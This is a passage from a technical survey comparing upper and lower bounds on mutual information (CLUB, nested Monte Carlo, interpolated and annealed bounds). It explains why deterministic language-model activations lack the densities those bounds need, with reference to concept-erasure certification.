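With K = 2, the leave-one-out density for one sample is just the conditional density of the other, and the bound becomes:

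E[log p(z₁|u₁) − log p(z₁|u₂)]

Since u₂ is independent of z₁, this is the average log-density of matched pairs minus that of unmatched pairs. *CLUB* introduced it as the contrastive log-ratio upper bound. Adding and subtracting log p(z) shows how far it lies above the mutual information:

CLUB = I(U;Z) + KL(p(u)p(z)||p(u,z))

The excess is the KL divergence from the product of the marginals to the joint distribution, so the bound is exact only if U and Z are independent. Mutual information is the same divergence with the two distributions swapped. In the running Gaussian example, the bound is 3 nats and the true mutual information is 0.693 nats.

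With a larger batch, CLUB averages the log-densities of more unmatched pairs, which reduces sampling noise but does not change the expectation. The leave-one-out bound averages the densities before taking the logarithm, so by Jensen's inequality it is never looser than CLUB. On the 20-dimensional Gaussian with 2 nats of information, CLUB is 4.43 nats at any batch size, while the leave-one-out bound is about 2.4 nats for a batch of 64, according to the first-order formula. Both bounds are infinite in the example with 1,000 separate values.

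In return, CLUB is simple to calculate. Averages of log-densities don't underflow, and the paper attributes the method's numerical stability to this linear form. One random unmatched pair per sample is also enough to keep the same expectation, so the number of density evaluations grows in proportion to the batch size. The leave-one-out bound needs about K² density evaluations, and using fewer loosens the bound. The paper's full-batch estimator is slightly too low on average because its N² comparisons include the N matched pairs. Its expectation is (N−1)/N times the bound, which is 1.6% too low for a batch of 64.

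### Nested Monte Carlo

The same estimator has a longer history in experimental design, where it is called nested Monte Carlo. It draws N outcomes and, for each one, M fresh parameter values. Its expectation equals the leave-one-out bound when M = K − 1. A leave-one-out batch instead reuses its samples, which saves draws but makes the K terms depend on one another.

An accuracy of ε requires both the bias, which is of order 1/M, and the sampling error, which is of order 1/√N, to shrink to order ε. M must therefore be of order 1/ε and N of order 1/ε². The total computation is of order 1/ε³, so one more decimal place of accuracy takes a thousand times as much computation.

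Goda and colleagues reduce the computation to order 1/ε². Their multilevel method starts with a crude estimate from few inner samples, then adds corrections for repeatedly doubling their number, M. For each correction, they split the inner samples in half and compare the logarithm of the full average with the mean of the logarithms of the two half-averages. These differences vary little when M is large, so most of the outer samples can go to the levels with small M, which take less computation.

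The corrections add up to the nested estimate at the largest M, so the expectation is still an upper bound. In a linear Gaussian test with a true value of 4.457 nats, the method gave 4.458 and was more than 380 times as efficient as nested Monte Carlo at the same accuracy. It was about 30 times as efficient for a model of how a drug passes through the body. In both tests, the researchers added importance sampling to avoid underflow.

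Coons and Huan (2025), in *A Multi-fidelity Estimator of the Expected Information Gain*, address outcomes that are slow to simulate by combining a few runs of an accurate simulator with many runs of faster approximations. This cut the variance by a factor of ten to a hundred in their tests. Their estimator has the same expectation as the nested estimator on the accurate simulator, so it has the same bias.

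### Learning where to sample

A further way to reduce the bias is to draw u from places that could plausibly have produced z. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* trains a proposal q(u|z), a density that approximates p(u|z), and reweights its samples:

I(U;Z) ≤ E[log p(z|u₀) − log (1/L) Σ p(u_ℓ)p(z|u_ℓ)/q(u_ℓ|z)]

Here u₀ is the value that produced z, and u₁, …, u_L are drawn from the proposal q(u|z). If q(u|z) = p(u), the weights all equal 1 and the formula is ordinary nested Monte Carlo.

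The paper proves three properties of this variational nested Monte Carlo bound:

- The bound never rises as L grows.
- It converges to the mutual information as L goes to infinity, even if the proposal is imperfect.
- It is exact for every L if the proposal equals p(u|z).

When the proposal is p(u), the first property also implies that a larger batch never loosens the leave-one-out bound. The researchers trained the proposal with L = 1 and then used many more samples for the final estimate.

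Adding u₀ to the average again produces a lower bound, which Foster and colleagues show rises with L towards the mutual information. A learned proposal also raises the limit of ln K. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that a lower bound of this kind, with K samples in total, is at least the Barber–Agakov bound for the same proposal and at most ln K above it. If the proposal is p(u), the Barber–Agakov bound is zero, so the limit is still ln K. With a proposal whose Barber–Agakov bound is 8 nats, 64 samples could give up to 12.16 nats.

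When the mutual information is very large, Brekelmans and colleagues recommend annealed importance sampling, which moves each sample from the proposal towards p(u|z) through a series of intermediate distributions. The bias falls linearly with the number of steps, so the method does not require exponentially many samples.

These improvements require the density p(u), not just samples from it. An experimenter knows this density because it is part of the statistical model. Nobody knows the density of real texts or photographs, so, as Brekelmans and colleagues note, their methods cannot directly estimate the information between real data and its encoding. One can still bound I(X;Z) for a text encoder by drawing texts at random, but this again requires exponentially many samples.

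### When U has only a few values

If p(z|c) were known for each label c, summing p(c)p(z|c) over the labels would give the exact marginal, with no need for a random batch. Averaging the log-ratio of p(z|c) to this marginal over samples of Z would then estimate I(C;Z) without bias.

Closed-form bounds are still useful when there are many components, or when a training procedure needs a new value at every step. Suppose Z comes from component pᵢ with probability cᵢ. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, bound the entropy of the mixture using only distances between pairs of components. Subtracting the average entropy of the components turns this into a bound on the mutual information:

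I(U;Z) ≤ −Σᵢ cᵢ ln Σⱼ cⱼ exp(−KL(pᵢ||pⱼ))

The proof writes the log-density of the mixture as the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of the component log-densities. This function is convex, so replacing each component log-density with its average can only lower the result. Mutual information contains the log-density of the mixture with a minus sign, so the replacement can only raise the mutual information estimate.

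Replacing the KL divergence with the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln ∫√(pᵢpⱼ), gives a lower bound. The two bounds agree when every pair of components is either identical or far apart. Kolchinsky and Tracey found in simulations that their bounds were much tighter than older ones.

Lee (2026) continues this approach in *On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions*, writing the entropy of a mixture as the average entropy of its components plus the information that Z carries about the label. The second term depends on how much the components overlap, which Lee measures with the integrals ∫pᵢpⱼ. These integrals give a lower bound on the entropy that can be very loose in high dimensions. When the components are identical Gaussians, the bound is too low by 0.153 nats per dimension, or 118 nats for a vector of 768 entries. Lee adds this amount back and clips the resulting information estimate to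 between zero and H(C). The resulting approximation is accurate at both extremes, but it is no longer a bound.

The following table shows these formulas for two equally likely labels whose activations follow one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1. All values are in nats.

| Distance between means | Bhattacharyya lower bound | True information | Lee's approximation | KL upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
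| 1 | 0.061 | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.219 |
| 3 | 0.412 | 0.527 | 0.593 | 0.682 |
| 6 | 0.682 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

As the means approach each other, the KL upper bound tends to twice the true information. This would be acceptable for certifying an erasure, since twice a very small number is still small. But computing the bound requires the divergence between the distributions for the two labels, and the simple expression for that divergence relies on both being Gaussian.

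For a stochastic encoder, the N inputs in a dataset can serve as the mixture components. The mixture's exact mutual information then measures how well Z identifies an input within the dataset. For a random dataset, this is the inclusive bound with K = N, so on average it is lower than the mutual information for the whole population. The pairwise bound is an upper bound only on the dataset's mutual information and never exceeds ln N, so it can also fall below the population value.

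### How the batch bounds perform

The experiments of Poole and colleagues on the 20-dimensional Gaussian agree with the theory. When the batch was too small, the leave-one-out bound had high bias and high variance. The inclusive formula had low variance, but once it reached its ceiling, its error grew with the mutual information. The researchers concluded that none of the estimators they studied had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch was small.

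*CLUB* tested the bounds as training penalties by repeating the MNIST experiment of Alemi, Fischer and colleagues with different estimates of I(X;Z). The encoder's density was known, so the upper bounds needed no fitted conditional. For comparison, the paper included NWJ, MINE and InfoNCE, three estimators built from lower bounds. InfoNCE is the inclusive formula with a learned score instead of the density.

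| Estimator used as the penalty | Classification error |
|---|---|
| NWJ | 1.29% |
| InfoNCE | 1.24% |
| MINE | 1.17% |
| KL-to-marginal bound | 1.13% |
| CLUB | 1.12% |
| CLUB, one unmatched pair per sample | 1.10% |
| Leave-one-out bound | Training failed |

The researchers attribute the leave-one-out failure to numerical instability. Knowing the conditional density was therefore not enough to make the bound usable in training. The bound may still give a good measurement for a finished encoder, where no gradients are needed and the batch can be much larger.

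The other differences are small. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the gap between CLUB and the KL-to-marginal bound is a single image. The best version of CLUB with a fitted density did slightly better still, with an error of 1.06%. The researchers suggest that the extra noise helped the classifier generalise, so the ranking is weak evidence of which bound is tightest.

*Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* provides a more direct test, because the true values in its A/B-test and consumer-preference problems are known. The next table extends the earlier comparison with the version that uses a learned proposal, the Laplace approximation (which replaces p(u|z) with a Gaussian), and the spread of each estimator. Each cell gives the root-mean-square bias, then the square root of the mean variance, both in nats.

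| Method | A/B test | Consumer preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Nested Monte Carlo | 2.17, 0.59 | 0.28, 0.29 |
| Variational nested Monte Carlo | 0.06, 0.06 | 0.06, 0.10 |
| KL-to-marginal bound | 0.27, 0.08 | 0.03, 0.04 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.29, 0.31 |

Learning a proposal reduced the bias of nested Monte Carlo by a factor of about 37 in the A/B test and about four in the preference problem. The KL-to-marginal bound was still more accurate in the preference problem, where its density had to cover fewer dimensions than a proposal over the parameters would. The Laplace approximation was the most accurate method in the A/B test because it is exact for that test's linear Gaussian model. These results come from only five runs of each method, and the unknowns were a handful of parameters, not documents.

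The ranking can change with more computation, because the choice of density family does not limit the accuracy of variational nested Monte Carlo. Its error keeps falling, but only at the slow rate of nested sampling, where halving the error takes eight times the computation.

### Bounds without an inner average

Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm (2026), in *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design*, avoid estimating the marginal at each outcome. If the joint density is smooth and Z has finite variance, they show that:

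I(U;Z) ≤ ½ ln(|Σ_Z|/|Σ_noise|)

The bars denote determinants, and Σ_Z is the covariance matrix of Z. Σ_noise is the inverse of the average Fisher information, which measures how sharply log p(z|u) changes with z. A similar formula gives a lower bound. The researchers designed both bounds for choosing which measurements to take in large physical models, where nested sampling requires too much computation.

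For an encoder that adds Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance, Σ_noise is that covariance. The upper bound then equals the KL-to-marginal bound with the best Gaussian as q, so it also holds when U is a label. In the running Gaussian example, it gives ½ ln 4 = 0.693 nats, which is the exact mutual information.

For the two-label mixtures in the earlier table, the single-Gaussian bound gives 0.112, 0.589 and 1.151 nats at distances of 1, 3 and 6. It is tighter than the pairwise KL bound at distances of 1 and 3, and almost exact at 1. At a distance of 6 it exceeds the entropy of the label, because the mixture then has two separate peaks and a single Gaussian describes it poorly. More data would not close the gap between this bound and the true value, whereas the leave-one-out bound would approach the true value as the batch grew.

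## What do the interpolated bounds interpolate, and are they upper or lower bounds?

The KL-to-marginal bound uses a density q(z) chosen by the researcher, and the leave-one-out bound uses an average over a batch. Poole and colleagues also proposed interpolated bounds, which blend a batch average with a learned q(z), but these are all lower bounds on the mutual information. A similar blend gives an upper bound, but it requires a leave-one-out average and a known conditional density.

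### A lower bound from any positive function

The interpolated bounds start from an inequality that requires no densities. For any positive function r(u,z):

I(U;Z) ≥ 1 + E[log r(u,z)] − E′[r(u,z)]

Here E averages over matched pairs, where z came from u, and E′ averages over pairs whose u and z were drawn independently. The proof applies log x ≤ x − 1 to x = r(u,z)p(z)/p(z|u) and averages both sides over matched pairs. The left side becomes E[log r] − I(U;Z). On the right side p(z|u) cancels, leaving an average over independent pairs, E′[r] − 1.

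The two sides are equal when r is the true ratio p(z|u)/p(z). A researcher who doesn't know this ratio can train a neural network f(u,z), called a critic, to score how well u and z match, and set r = e^(f−1). This gives the Nguyen-Wainwright-Jordan (NWJ) bound.

With a good enough critic, NWJ can reach any value of the mutual information, but its estimates are very noisy because the average over independent pairs depends heavily on rare pairs with an enormous ratio. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* proves that even with the ideal critic, the variance is at least (e^I − 1)/n for n independent pairs. With 64 pairs, the standard deviation is at least 0.32 nats when the mutual information is 2 nats, and at least 18.6 nats when it is 10.

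### Blending in a batch average

To reduce this noise, Poole and colleagues take a matched pair (u₁, z), draw K − 1 further values of u independently, and average the critic's scores over all K:

m(z) = (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(uⱼ,z)

The interpolated bound then uses the ratio

r = e^f(u₁,z) / (α m(z) + (1−α) q(z))

where q is a learned positive function and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The extra values of u are independent of the matched pair, so the inequality holds for any fixed choice of them, and therefore also on average. The result is a lower bound for every f, q and α.

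At α = 0 the batch average disappears and the formula is the NWJ bound, with q rescaling the critic. At α = 1 it is InfoNCE, because the first and last terms of the inequality cancel. In the last term, z is independent of all K values of u, so those values are interchangeable and the average of e^f(u₁,z)/m(z) equals the average of m(z)/m(z), which is 1. The remaining term is E[log(e^f(u₁,z)/m(z))]. If the critic is log p(z|u), this is the inclusive batch bound.

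The weight α also limits how large the interpolated bound can be. Since m(z) is at least e^f(u₁,z)/K, the ratio r cannot exceed K/α, so Poole and colleagues give ln(K/α) as the limit. Strictly, ln(K/α) limits only the logarithmic term. When α is below 1, the other two terms can add almost 1 nat, so the limit on the whole bound is 1 + ln(K/α). With a batch of 64, the logarithmic term can reach 4.16 nats at α = 1 and 8.76 nats at α = 0.01.

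A smaller α therefore allows higher estimates but increases their variance. It also slightly complicates the calculation, because the subtracted term no longer equals 1. Estimating that term requires a z that is independent of every u in the average. Poole and colleagues obtain this z by holding out one element of the batch.

InfoNCE stays below the true mutual information even when the batch is large enough for its ceiling to exceed that value. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) derive a sharper limit in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. A batch of four has a ceiling of 2 bits, but if the true value is also 2 bits, InfoNCE cannot exceed 1.19 bits. A batch of 64 raises this limit to 1.93 bits.

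Their alternative, InfoNCE-anchor, also trains the critic on batches that contain no matched pair. The critic can then learn the density ratio itself, whereas InfoNCE learns it only up to an arbitrary factor. For very large batches, the training objective behaves like a family of bounds ranging from Donsker–Varadhan to NWJ, all of which are also lower bounds. The final estimate inserts the learned ratio into the definition of mutual information, which reduces the bias, but the result is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound.

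### How accurate the interpolated bounds are

Poole and colleagues compared the bounds on the 20-dimensional Gaussian problem and on a harder version that multiplies Z by a random matrix and cubes each coordinate. This transformation is invertible, so it does not change the mutual information. For each bound, they searched over learning rates, network designs and batch sizes from 64 to 512, and reported the best result. All values in the table are in nats.

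| True mutual information | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gaussian, learned critic** | | | | | |
| Interpolated | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| InfoNCE | 1.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| NWJ | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| **Cubed, learned critic** | | | | | |
| Interpolated | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| InfoNCE | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| NWJ | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
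| **Gaussian, known p(z\|u)** | | | | | |
| InfoNCE | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| NWJ, learning only q | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The interpolated bound was at least as accurate as the other bounds with a learned critic at every level, but at 10 nats it was still 1.1 nats too low on the Gaussian problem and 1.8 nats too low on the cubed version. Some of the NWJ error came from unstable training. Training the critic on a steadier objective based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and using NWJ only for the final estimate, raised the last NWJ figure on the cubed problem from 6.9 to 7.6 nats.

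The researchers also tried two other interpolations. One took a weighted average of the InfoNCE and NWJ bounds, and the other used the product m(z)^α q(z)^(1−α) as the denominator. Neither reduced bias or variance as well as the original interpolation. The best α depended on the problem. For training an encoder, values near 1 gave the most accurate gradients when the batch and the mutual information were small, and values near 0 did when both were large.

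More training data does not remove the ceiling. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026), the InfoNCE estimate for one pair of correlated Gaussians was 5.92 with 3,162 training samples and 5.95 with 100,000. Two diffusion-based estimators, which are not lower bounds of this kind, settled near 7.8.

### What a known density adds

The last two rows of Poole and colleagues' table show that a known density does not help every formula. InfoNCE with the known density reached only 4.8 nats, because knowing the ideal critic doesn't remove the limit of ln K. InfoNCE with a learned critic reached 6.0. The known-density version probably used a smaller batch, since 4.8 is just below ln 128 = 4.85, the limit for 128 samples.

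NWJ improved much more. With p(z|u) known, the ratio becomes p(z|u)/q(z), so only q has to be learned. The estimates then matched the true value at all five levels. But Z has a standard normal marginal in this test, which made q easy to learn, so the result is weak evidence about activations with a complicated marginal.

The NWJ formula with a known density is closely related to the KL-to-marginal bound. Averaging p(z|u) over independent u gives p(z), so the inequality becomes:

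I(U;Z) ≥ E[log p(z|u)/q(z)] + 1 − ∫ p(z)²/q(z) dz

The first term on the right is the KL-to-marginal bound. A single normalised q therefore gives both an upper bound and a lower bound. They differ by ∫p²/q − 1, the chi-square divergence between p(z) and q(z), which is zero only when the two densities agree.

In the running Gaussian example, where the true value is 0.693 nats, the two bounds are:

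| q | NWJ lower bound | KL-to-marginal upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | −∞ | 1.500 |
| N(0,3) | 0.655 | 0.716 |
| N(0,5) | 0.684 | 0.705 |
| N(0,16) | 0.499 | 1.011 |

The lower bound is far more sensitive than the upper bound to a q that is too narrow. It is finite only if the variance of q exceeds 2, which is half the variance of the true marginal. A standard normal q therefore gives a usable upper bound but no lower bound.

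High dimensions make this worse, because the integral ∫p²/q multiplies across independent coordinates. With q = N(0,5) in each of 768 coordinates, the integral is about 6.4 million, so the lower bound is useless. Multiplying q by a constant helps, and the lower bound remains valid because it doesn't require q to be normalised. The best constant is the integral, which reduces the distance between the bounds to ln ∫p²/q, or 15.7 nats in this case. The upper bound must keep the normalised q.

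A pair of bounds is useful when nobody knows the true value. *Design Amortization for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2022) recommends comparing methods by how tightly their pairs of bounds confine it. The NWJ lower bound in such a pair can be misleading because its correction term must be estimated from samples. Suppose q is exactly right and U and Z are jointly Gaussian with 10 nats of mutual information. The average ratio over independent samples of U and Z has an expectation of 1, but with 64 sample pairs its standard deviation is about 2,750. Almost every batch misses the rare pairs that bring the expectation up to 1, so its average is near zero. The estimated lower bound is then almost 1 nat above the estimated upper bound.

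The problem is much milder when little information remains. At 0.1 nats, the standard deviation of the average ratio is about 0.015 with 1,000 independent pairs.

### An upper bound from the same ingredients

Blending in a second density protects the leave-one-out bound against the numerical instability that *Compressed Predictive Information Coding* (2022) also warns about. Let qᵢ(z) be the average of p(z|uⱼ) over the other K − 1 samples, and let q(z) be a normalised density fixed before the batch is drawn. Define:

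bᵢ(z) = α qᵢ(z) + (1−α) q(z)

This blend is normalised, because it is a weighted average of normalised densities, and it does not depend on pair i. The proof of the leave-one-out bound therefore applies unchanged:

I(U;Z) ≤ E[(1/K) Σᵢ log p(zᵢ|uᵢ)/bᵢ(zᵢ)]

This blended upper bound follows directly from the KL-to-marginal bound, and it exceeds the mutual information by E[KL(p(z)||bᵢ(z))]. KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so the blended bound is never higher than α times the leave-one-out bound plus 1 − α times the KL-to-marginal bound. A product blend, qᵢ^α q^(1−α), would only give this weighted average, because its logarithm is the weighted average of the two logarithms. It would also be infinite whenever the leave-one-out bound is.

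The additive blend is finite whenever the KL-to-marginal bound is finite and α is below 1. Since bᵢ(z) is at least (1−α)q(z), the blended bound exceeds the KL-to-marginal bound by at most ln(1/(1−α)). By the same argument, it exceeds the leave-one-out bound by at most ln(1/α). With α = ½, it exceeds the tighter of these two bounds by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

In the earlier example, U has 1,000 equally likely values, whose activations fall in separate regions. The mutual information is ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats, and the leave-one-out bound is infinite. If each p(z|u) is uniform on a region of the same volume, and q is uniform over a space twice as large as all the regions together, the KL-to-marginal bound is ln 2,000 = 7.60 nats.

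With α = ½ and a batch of 64, the blended bound is 8.08 nats. This is finite but looser than the bound from q alone, because the other 63 samples usually miss the relevant region. With a batch of 1,001, the blended bound falls to 7.43 nats, which is tighter than the bound from q alone, while the leave-one-out bound is still infinite.

The choice of α matters for certifying that little information about a label remains, because 0.693 nats is the entire entropy of a balanced binary label. Like q, α should be tuned on separate samples.

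The average in the denominator must also leave out the sample's own term. If a formula uses the inclusive average instead and omits the correction terms that make Poole and colleagues' formula a lower bound, it gives the KL-to-marginal upper bound at α = 0 and the inclusive lower bound at α = 1. For α between 0 and 1, the result can be above or below the true mutual information.

*Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) extends the learned-proposal bounds to sequences of experiments. Unlike those bounds, the blended bound needs only random draws of u, not the density p(u).

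### Interpolating along a path of distributions

When both p(u) and p(z|u) are known, annealed importance sampling gives much tighter bounds. Mutual information is E[log p(z|u)] − E[log p(z)], and sampling estimates the first term easily. Brekelmans and colleagues estimate the second through a series of intermediate distributions. For a given z, the usual choice is the geometric path:

π_β(u) ∝ π₀(u)^(1−β) [p(u)p(z|u)]^β

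At β = 0 this is a starting distribution π₀ that is easy to sample, and at β = 1 it is p(u|z). If π₀ is p(u), the formula simplifies to p(u)p(z|u)^β, so z has no influence at β = 0 and its influence grows to full strength as β increases to 1.

The algorithm draws u from π₀ and then repeats two steps T times. First it raises β by 1/T and multiplies a running weight by the ratio of the new unnormalised density to the old one at the current u. Then it moves u at random by a rule that leaves the new distribution unchanged. The expected final weight is p(z), so by Jensen's inequality its logarithm is on average no higher than log p(z). Subtracting this underestimate gives an upper bound on the mutual information.

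For a lower bound, the algorithm runs in reverse from the u that produced z, which is an exact draw from p(u|z). The estimates of log p(z) are then too high on average.

Brekelmans and colleagues prove that, with perfect transitions, the distance between the two bounds for a given z is:

(1/T) [KL(p(u|z)||π₀(u)) + KL(π₀(u)||p(u|z))]

A transition is perfect if it produces an independent draw from the current intermediate distribution. If π₀ is p(u), the expression in brackets averages to the CLUB bound, which is 3 nats in the running Gaussian example. With perfect transitions, a hundred steps would therefore place the mutual information within an interval 0.03 nats wide. Real transitions are imperfect, so the interval may narrow more slowly, but the bounds still hold in expectation.

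The researchers tested the method on two kinds of image generator, variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs). They trained these on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. U is the random vector given to the generator, and Z is the image it produces. In the three models below, U has 100 dimensions. Each cell gives the estimated lower and upper bounds in nats.

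| Method | MNIST VAE | MNIST GAN | CIFAR GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw from p(u) | 0, 11,502 | 0, 1,740 | 0, 9,916,102 |
| A million draws from p(u) | 13.8, 2,248 | 13.8, 114.0 | 13.8, 1,903,855 |
| A million draws from a learned proposal | 58.4, 83.4 | 17.0, 58.0 | 33.8, 5,272 |
| Annealing from p(u) | 80.78, 80.84 | 26.47, 26.52 | 480.3, 488.1 |

The first row's upper bound is CLUB. The second row pairs the nested Monte Carlo upper bound with the inclusive bound, which is at its ceiling of ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats. Annealing used 30,000 distributions on MNIST and 100,000 on CIFAR. It enclosed the MNIST values to within 0.06 nats, but the CIFAR interval was about 8 nats wide. Brekelmans and colleagues estimate that matching annealing's lower bound on the CIFAR model without intermediate distributions would require at least e^460 samples.

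An upper bound alone can be much easier to obtain. For a smaller MNIST VAE with 10 latent dimensions, the true value was about 34.21 nats. With a learned proposal and only 1,000 draws, the upper bound was 34.24 and the lower bound was 31.69. But the same approach failed badly on the largest CIFAR model, even with a million draws.

Short annealing runs can also give loose upper bounds. With 500 distributions, the upper bound for the CIFAR GAN was 63,290 nats when annealing started from p(u) and 2,787 nats when it started from a learned Gaussian. The researchers averaged over 48 parallel runs on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR. They recommend adding parallel runs until the hardware is fully used, then using any remaining computation for more intermediate distributions, because extra runs often reduce the bias only logarithmically.

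Unlike the blended upper bound, annealing requires the density p(u) as well as p(z|u). In these experiments, the generator's designer chose p(u), and p(z|u) came from the model.

Brekelmans and colleagues also proposed a method, MINE-AIS, for the case where p(u) is known but p(z|u) is not. It trains a critic to replace the missing density and uses annealing to evaluate the resulting bound, which is only a lower bound. For an MNIST VAE with 20 latent dimensions, the bound was 57.7 nats and the true value was about 65.1. For a similar GAN, the bound was 40.8 nats and the true value was about 53.5.

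In experimental design, the upper bound is also unavailable without a known likelihood. *Step-DAD* (2025) evaluates its designs with a nested Monte Carlo upper bound when the likelihood is known. For models that can only simulate outcomes, it uses InfoNCE or NWJ with a learned critic, both of which are lower bounds.

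## Why do deterministic activations not supply the density these bounds need?

Every upper bound in the last three sections has the true conditional density p(z|u) in the numerator of its log-ratio. A deterministic activation Z = f(X) does not supply that density, whether U is the text or the label. Given the text, Z is a single point and has no density. Given the label, Z varies from text to text, but nobody can calculate its density at a particular value.

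*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of attempts to measure mutual information in deterministic networks, distinguishes the information an activation carries about the class label from the information it carries about the input. Information about the label is always finite, so one can at least hope to estimate it, but the review calls estimating information about the input "problematic, if not futile".

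### Conditioning on the text

The network returns the same vector f(x) every time it is given the text x, so the distribution of Z given x puts probability 1 on the point f(x). A continuous density q gives any single point a probability of zero. The KL divergence KL(p(z|x)||q(z)) is therefore infinite for every continuous q.

To see how this happens, replace the point with a narrow Gaussian of width σ in d dimensions. For small σ, its divergence from q is approximately:

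−d ln σ − (d/2) ln(2πe) − log q(f(x))

The first term grows without limit as σ shrinks. For a BERT activation with 768 entries, each halving of σ adds 532 nats.

The mutual information I(X;Z) between a continuous input X and a deterministic activation Z = f(X) is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) explains that the usual integral over densities does not apply because X and f(X) have no joint density. The general definition divides the ranges of X and Z into finitely many cells, computes the mutual information between the cell numbers, and takes the supremum over all such divisions. If X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Z = X, dividing each range into m equal cells gives ln m nats, which grows without limit as m increases.

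Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the input has a suitable continuous part and the activation function is leaky ReLU or a smooth, strictly increasing function such as tanh. Ordinary ReLU is an exception because it turns every negative number into zero, which can leave only finitely many possible activations.

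Texts are discrete, so the mutual information between a text X and its activation Z is finite. Since the text determines Z, I(X;Z) equals the entropy H(Z), which is at most H(X). It equals H(X) if no two texts share an activation.

This confused research on how networks learn. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had plotted I(X;Z) for a small classifier and reported that it fell during most of training. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues showed that the fall could not be real. The classifier had 4,096 equally likely inputs, and for almost all weights each input had its own activation, so the true value was ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats throughout training. The earlier plots had rounded each neuron's output into bins before computing the information. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves approached 8.3. They concluded that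 the binned figure measured how closely the activations clustered.

According to Amjad and Geiger, the experiments in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) gave the same constant, with I(X;Z) equal to the logarithm of the dataset's size throughout training.

### Do different texts have different activations?

Language models also seem to keep different texts distinct. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability 1, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token. The theorem covers decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, including GPT-2 and Llama.

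The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights therefore give the prompts identical activations with probability zero. Gradient descent preserves this property because its steps cannot move a positive share of the possible starting weights into a set with no volume.

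The team also searched 100,000 prompts for collisions, making about five billion comparisons per test, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. In a harder test, they took ten prompts with very similar activations and appended every word or word fragment in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none collided.

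The proof assumes real numbers, but computers store activations with finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested rounding in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models and found no collisions among the sampled prompts at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but a few with 4-bit activations. Nikolaou and colleagues found none with 4-bit weights. These results are compatible because rounding the weights produces a slightly different network, while rounding the activations can merge nearby vectors directly.

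BERT is not a decoder-only model, so the theorem does not apply to it. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that activations are distinct, and for BERT this remains a plausible assumption.

If different texts have different activations, the bounds on I(X;Z) are not useful for assessing erasure, even with probabilities in place of densities. The probability of z given x is 1 at z = f(x) and 0 elsewhere. For a batch of K different texts, the inclusive batch bound is then ln K and the leave-one-out bound is infinite. The KL-to-marginal bound becomes E[−log q(z)], where q assigns probabilities to individual activations. This can be finite, but it is at least H(Z), which equals H(X) and for real texts is far above the entropy of a binary label. An eraser cannot lower H(Z) unless it maps different texts to the same vector.

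The usual remedy is to add noise to the activations, as *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes, but that changes the variable whose information we measure.

### Conditioning on the label

A label such as gender does not fix the text, so the activations for one label form a cloud rather than a point. The label-conditional distribution p(z|c) describes this cloud, and it is easy to sample: pick a random biography with label c and run the network on it. The bounds, however, also need the value of p(z|c) at a given z. Because texts are discrete, this value is a probability:

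P(z|c) = Σ P(x|c), summed over all texts x with f(x) = z

This formula requires finding every text that produces z, and then knowing how common each of those texts is among texts with label c.

Brute force can find only the shortest texts, because the number of candidate prompts grows exponentially with their length (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens.

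Recovering the text is easier with the activations at every position, not just the last. In a decoder-only model, the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the SipIt algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues can recover the tokens one at a time, trying candidates until one reproduces the observed activation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt needs at most 320,000 trials. On Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of this size, SipIt recovered all 50 test prompts exactly and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. However, a classifier or an eraser often receives only one vector per text, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for the last activation alone to future work.

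Even a perfect inversion would leave P(x|c) unknown. Nobody knows the probability of a particular biography among all biographies of women. A language model could estimate it, but the proofs of the upper bounds require the true value.

Inversion would also make the activation irrelevant. If each activation comes from exactly one text, the ratio in the mutual information becomes:

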